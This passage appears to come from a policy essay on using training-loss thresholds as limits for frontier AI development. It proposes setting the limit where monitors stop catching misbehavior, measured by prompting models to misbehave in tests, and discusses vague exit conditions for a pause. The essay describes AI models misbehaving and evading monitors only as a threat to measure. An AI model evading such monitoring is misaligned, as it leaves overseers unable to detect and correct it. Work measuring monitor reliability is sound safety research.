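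Developers could also agree to move in small steps, going no more than 0.02 below the score of the last model that passed a full safety review. This rule assumes that so small a step rarely brings a large new danger, but it doesn't require developers to know the score at which danger begins. The assumption is uncertain because models can gain abilities suddenly. The rule also works only if the full review can detect new dangers.

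The most promising way to set the limit is the one in Altman and Brockman's statement, which is to choose the level at which people can no longer monitor models. Researchers can find this level without observing a catastrophe, by telling models to misbehave in a test and counting how often a monitor detects it. Suppose the monitor catches 98% of the attempts by a model with a loss of 0.76 and 95% by a model at 0.73. If the trend is a straight line, it would catch 92% at 0.70 and 90% at 0.68. Developers who want to catch at least 90% could then set the limit at 0.70, which leaves a small margin.

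This replaces a link that nobody can measure with one that companies can measure on every new model. It also weakens the case for making loss the limit, because developers who can measure how often monitoring works could write that number into the rule instead. They could then use loss to estimate roughly when to expect trouble, and the rule would still cover the effects of reinforcement learning because the test would be on the finished model. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, argues for a similar approach that checks what agents do in isolated environments and whether they respect restrictions on their access.

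Developers would also have to agree on when a limit ends. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. The condition "a successor to chain-of-thought monitors" is too vague for a contract, because a company that wants to continue can call almost any new monitor a successor. A usable condition would state in advance what share of misbehavior the monitor has to catch, on which models, and who measures this. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that if nobody works out such mechanisms now, policymakers will resort to a flawed one later. At OpenAI's recent pace, developers who had agreed only on the number 0.70 would be arguing about the exit condition by the spring, with their next models on hold.
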